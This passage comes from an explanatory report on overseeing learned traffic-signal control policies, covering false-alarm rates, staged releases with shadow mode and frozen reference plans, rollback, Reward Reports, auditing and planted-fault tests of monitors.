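A false-alarm rate that seems low at one junction can overwhelm a city. If each of 1,000 junctions has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm every hour, the control room receives

1,000 × 168 × 0.01 = 1,680 false alarms a week

If there are also two real faults, and the monitor catches both, only one alarm in 841 is worth acting on. Checking each alarm for ten minutes would take 280 hours a week, the work of about eight full-time staff. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, as controllers did before the crash at Fort Totten.

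CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries. Operational technology means computers that control physical equipment, and the guidance lists traffic control as an example.

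Requiring two monitors to agree before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms. If each has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, both give a false alarm in the same hour only 0.01 per cent of the time, which makes about 17 a week. But if each catches 80 per cent of real faults, the two together catch only 64 per cent. The monitors' errors must also be independent, since a storm that confuses both could make them give false alarms at the same time.

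The control room can group related alarms, so that if a storm causes 300 junctions to report trouble within ten minutes, staff get one message about the weather rather than 300 about traffic signals. It can also rank the remaining alarms by the number of people affected, so that an engineer with time to check 20 cases a week checks the most important ones. It can send immediate warnings only about possible danger.

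### Releasing a new version

Good monitoring is much easier if new versions of the policy arrive one at a time. A city could release each one in stages:

1. Engineers test it in a simulator, then on a spare signal controller that isn't connected to any lights.
2. They run it in shadow mode on live data.
3. They let it control about ten junctions, including some quiet ones and at least one crossing that many older or disabled people use.
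4. At those junctions, it alternates with a frozen reference plan, with the order of the periods chosen at random.
5. If it does well for each group of road users, they extend it to 100 junctions and then to the rest.

The first two stages can reveal software crashes, forbidden actions and strange decisions, but they can't show how much delay the policy would cause on the street. In shadow mode, the old timings still control the lights, so the policy's decisions don't affect the traffic it receives readings from. If it would have given a side street ten more seconds of green, the cars that would have got through in that time are still in the queue at the next reading.

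The reference plan has to stay frozen because comparisons with the previous version can hide a slow decline. If every weekly version adds 1 per cent to delay, no single comparison will look alarming, but delay will be 22 per cent higher after 20 weeks. The lights can return to the reference plan for one day in ten, which gives up about a tenth of the system's benefit. The plan goes out of date as traffic changes, so engineers should replace it from time to time and keep the old results.

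The alternating test takes time. With the formula from the Tees Valley trial, if delay at a junction varies by 8 per cent from day to day, finding a difference of 3 per cent takes

16 × (8 ÷ 3)² ≈ 114 days

under each arrangement. Ten junctions could supply those results in 12 days each, or 24 days altogether, if their delays varied independently. Bad weather affects all of them at once, so a month or more is realistic.

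A live policy that relearns every week would be on its fourth or fifth version before the city could judge the first. To avoid this, the city can let a copy of the policy learn in the background and release a frozen version every month or two. Or it can let the live policy keep changing and use monitoring only to catch large harms, without knowing whether the latest version is slightly better or worse.

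### Going back

Rollback means restoring an earlier version of the policy. It requires the city to store each version with its settings, limits and a record of the sensors it used. A stored version may not work if somebody has since moved a camera, so engineers should retest stored versions whenever the equipment changes.

Choosing which version to restore can be difficult. If a detector fails on Monday and the alarm sounds on Thursday, a policy that learns live will have learned from three days of false readings. The engineers should restore Sunday's version, because Wednesday's would bring the error back, and delete the bad data before any retraining.

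Rollback also doesn't restore earlier traffic conditions immediately. Queues still have to clear, and drivers who have found a new route may keep using it. A short rollback test can therefore make the old version look worse than it was.

CISA recommends that operators record a known good state and set thresholds for returning to systems without AI. For traffic signals, that could mean going back to fixed timings. It also recommends planning in advance how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails.

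The table gives one possible set of arrangements. Its thresholds are only examples.

| Signal | Immediate response | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A detector reports no traffic for longer than expected | The controller treats the reading as missing and gives that approach its usual green | Maintenance engineer |
| A new version differs from the approved one in more than 5 per cent of recorded situations | The version stays out of service | Signal engineer |
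| Guards step in twice as often as usual | The junction returns to the previous version | Engineer responsible for the policy |
| The cumulative sum for pedestrian waits exceeds its threshold | The junction returns to the reference plan | Signal engineer and the city's accessibility officer |
| Traffic rises sharply on a parallel street | The city pauses further releases | Network manager, after hearing from residents |
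| Staff miss a planted fault | The city pauses further releases | Head of the control room |

The software can carry out most of these responses without permission, because people have already approved the plan or version it returns to. But a person should approve restarting the new policy. Otherwise the reference plan would shorten the waits, the software would switch the new policy back on, and the same pedestrians would wait longer again.

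The supplier can help find the cause of an alarm but shouldn't decide whether the harm is acceptable, because it has an interest in keeping its product running.

### Reward Reports

People outside the control room need to be able to use the monitoring records. CISA advises operators to log an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and to record the software under its own identity. An investigator can then tell a change made by the policy from one made by an engineer. The logs need little storage. At one decision per 90-second cycle and a kilobyte per decision, 1,000 junctions would produce about one gigabyte a day.

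Raw logs don't explain why a city chose its objective or what it expected to happen. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that does. A Reward Report has six sections:

1. System details, including who runs the system and how to contact them.
2. The intended goal, the measures in the reward and any known ways in which the system fails.
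3. The people and institutions affected, and how they can contest a decision.
4. The technical design, including how often the system retrains.
5. The tests and their results.
6. Plans for maintenance, including when to review the report and a log of every change.

An earlier policy paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), presented reward reports mainly as documentation to write before a system enters service. Gilbert and colleagues want the operator to keep updating them, because some of a system's effects appear only once it is in use. The operator also has to list "oversight metrics", which are measures outside the reward that somebody should still watch, and explain why they aren't in the reward.

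The paper includes an invented report on traffic control in which software advises automated vehicles how to accelerate near a motorway exit in Oakland, California, to prevent stop-and-go waves. The reward favours steady speeds and safe gaps between vehicles. After launch, the system performs worse than the simulator predicted. A review finds that the simulated stretch of road was too short, and the designers lengthen it from 500 to 800 metres.

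Diesel vehicles, which the system holds back, cause more trouble. The original oversight metrics don't show this because they count all vehicles together. The operator learns of the problem from residents' complaints, then adds a separate measure for diesel traffic and sets up a task force. The problem is still unsolved in the sixth version of the report, although the system is within its thresholds on the key performance measures.

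This example shows how a written history could help a new official see what went wrong, who complained and what the operator tried. But the example is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence that the reports prevent harm. It also dates the discovery of the diesel problem to version 0.3 in one place and version 0.4 in another, which shows how easily such a record can become unreliable.

The invented arrangements involve more human approval than they first seem to. Officials from the state and two cities meet every six weeks, and the system is retrained after each meeting. The cities can contest the system's performance and propose a return to an earlier version. However, the state agency that runs the system decides whether records of public comments go into the report. An outside body would be better suited to keep the record.

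### Auditing the results

The International Transport Forum recommends building auditability into any algorithm that could have a large effect. A supplier could explain what the software does in "pseudo-code", a structured description that people can read, without revealing the source code. This would work well for a guard, such as "never keep pedestrians waiting for more than 90 seconds", but would be much less informative about a neural network with thousands of adjustable numbers.

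The Forum also recommends auditing a system's observed effects, not necessarily its algorithm. Companies including Uber, Waymo and the traffic supplier Kapsch TrafficCom belong to the board that funded this advice, which would spare them from disclosing much of their code. The advice is still sensible for a system that changes itself, because an audit of last month's code may not apply to this month's. An auditor with cameras at the crossing can measure harm whichever version of the code caused it, but finding the cause still requires the stored versions and the logs.

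According to the International Transport Forum, the amount of oversight should depend on the risk. A junction beside a hospital would then get more attention than one on a quiet road. A city should still inspect some quiet junctions at random, in case it initially underestimated the risk.

The Forum's advice to compare algorithms with human decisions is also useful. If auditors find that a learned policy makes pedestrians wait 70 seconds, they should check how long pedestrians waited under the engineers' plan. If the old wait was 80 seconds, replacing the policy would achieve little.

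In Europe, the law may also require some of these systems to be monitored, but reporting to a regulator doesn't give residents the data they would need to check a junction themselves.

### What monitoring misses

A cumulative sum that needs four hourly readings is too slow to prevent some harms, such as a blocked junction delaying an ambulance, so the city still needs safeguards that act immediately. CISA warns that problems with AI in direct control can grow before operators notice them. It recommends limiting such control when no human is involved and, where AI is changing the control logic itself, adding points at which a person can intervene.

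That advice counts against relying on monitoring alone. But it is very general, covering dams and chemical processes as well as traffic. A signal that gives a side street five seconds too little green is rarely an emergency, and pausing the automatic tuning when waits pass a threshold would let a person intervene without approving every timing.

Serious crashes are too rare for a city to detect an increase quickly. In a city with 500 injury crashes a year at its signals, the total typically varies by about 22 from year to year through chance alone. A policy that caused 5 per cent more crashes would add 25, which a single year's figures couldn't reliably show. Near misses are more common and cameras can count them, but the city would first have to establish that near misses predict crashes.

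People who give up on a crossing disappear from the data. If ten older people wait an average of 80 seconds and 90 other people wait an average of 40, the overall average is 44. If the older people then stop coming because the wait is too long, the average falls to 40 and the monitor records an improvement. Counting the people in each group as well as timing them would show that fewer older people were using the crossing, though it might take interviews to find out why.

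Monitoring is also limited to effects that somebody thought to measure. *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* (Gilbert, 2021) argues that self-driving cars will change how roads work in ways that nobody can fully anticipate, just as cars created the idea of jaywalking. Gilbert therefore doubts that anyone can define fairness or safety completely in advance. The same point applies to traffic signals, although they are a more modest change. A city needs a way to add new measures when residents report something that the old ones don't cover.

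Monitoring can replace approval of individual timings, but people still have to approve the measures, the thresholds and the reference plan, because an alarm cannot determine what pedestrians should have to accept. Someone has to decide that 45 seconds is a normal wait, that an extra 5 seconds is tolerable, and which groups to measure.

### How a city could tell that monitoring is enough

A city could plant faults in its data to measure how many its monitors catch. People outside the monitoring team would choose the faults and add them without warning. The faults should include slow drift and harm to a small group, as well as obvious failures. If the monitors and staff caught all of 59 randomly chosen faults, the city could be 95 per cent confident that they would catch at least 95 per cent of faults of those kinds. The city would learn little about kinds of fault that the testers hadn't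 imagined.

Inspections can help with those. Say the monitors find 40 real faults in a year, and inspectors who visit junctions at random find 20, of which the monitors had also found 10. If the two methods work independently, the total number of faults is about

40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

so the monitors find only half of them. The true total is probably higher, because an obvious fault is easier for both methods to find. A city could make this estimate with a few inspectors and a list of what they found, and the faults that only the inspectors found would show what the monitors need to measure next.

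The tests should also record how long each fault lasted. In the example of 100 timing changes, if staff reversed every bad change within a day, the total loss would be 66 hours with monitoring alone and 167 hours with one-day approval followed by the same monitoring. That would be a good reason to stop requiring approval for ordinary timing changes. If each bad change lost 20 hours a day, however, the total would be 660 hours with monitoring alone and 464 hours with approval first. Changes that could do that much harm would still need an engineer's approval, even if the monitor caught every bad change.
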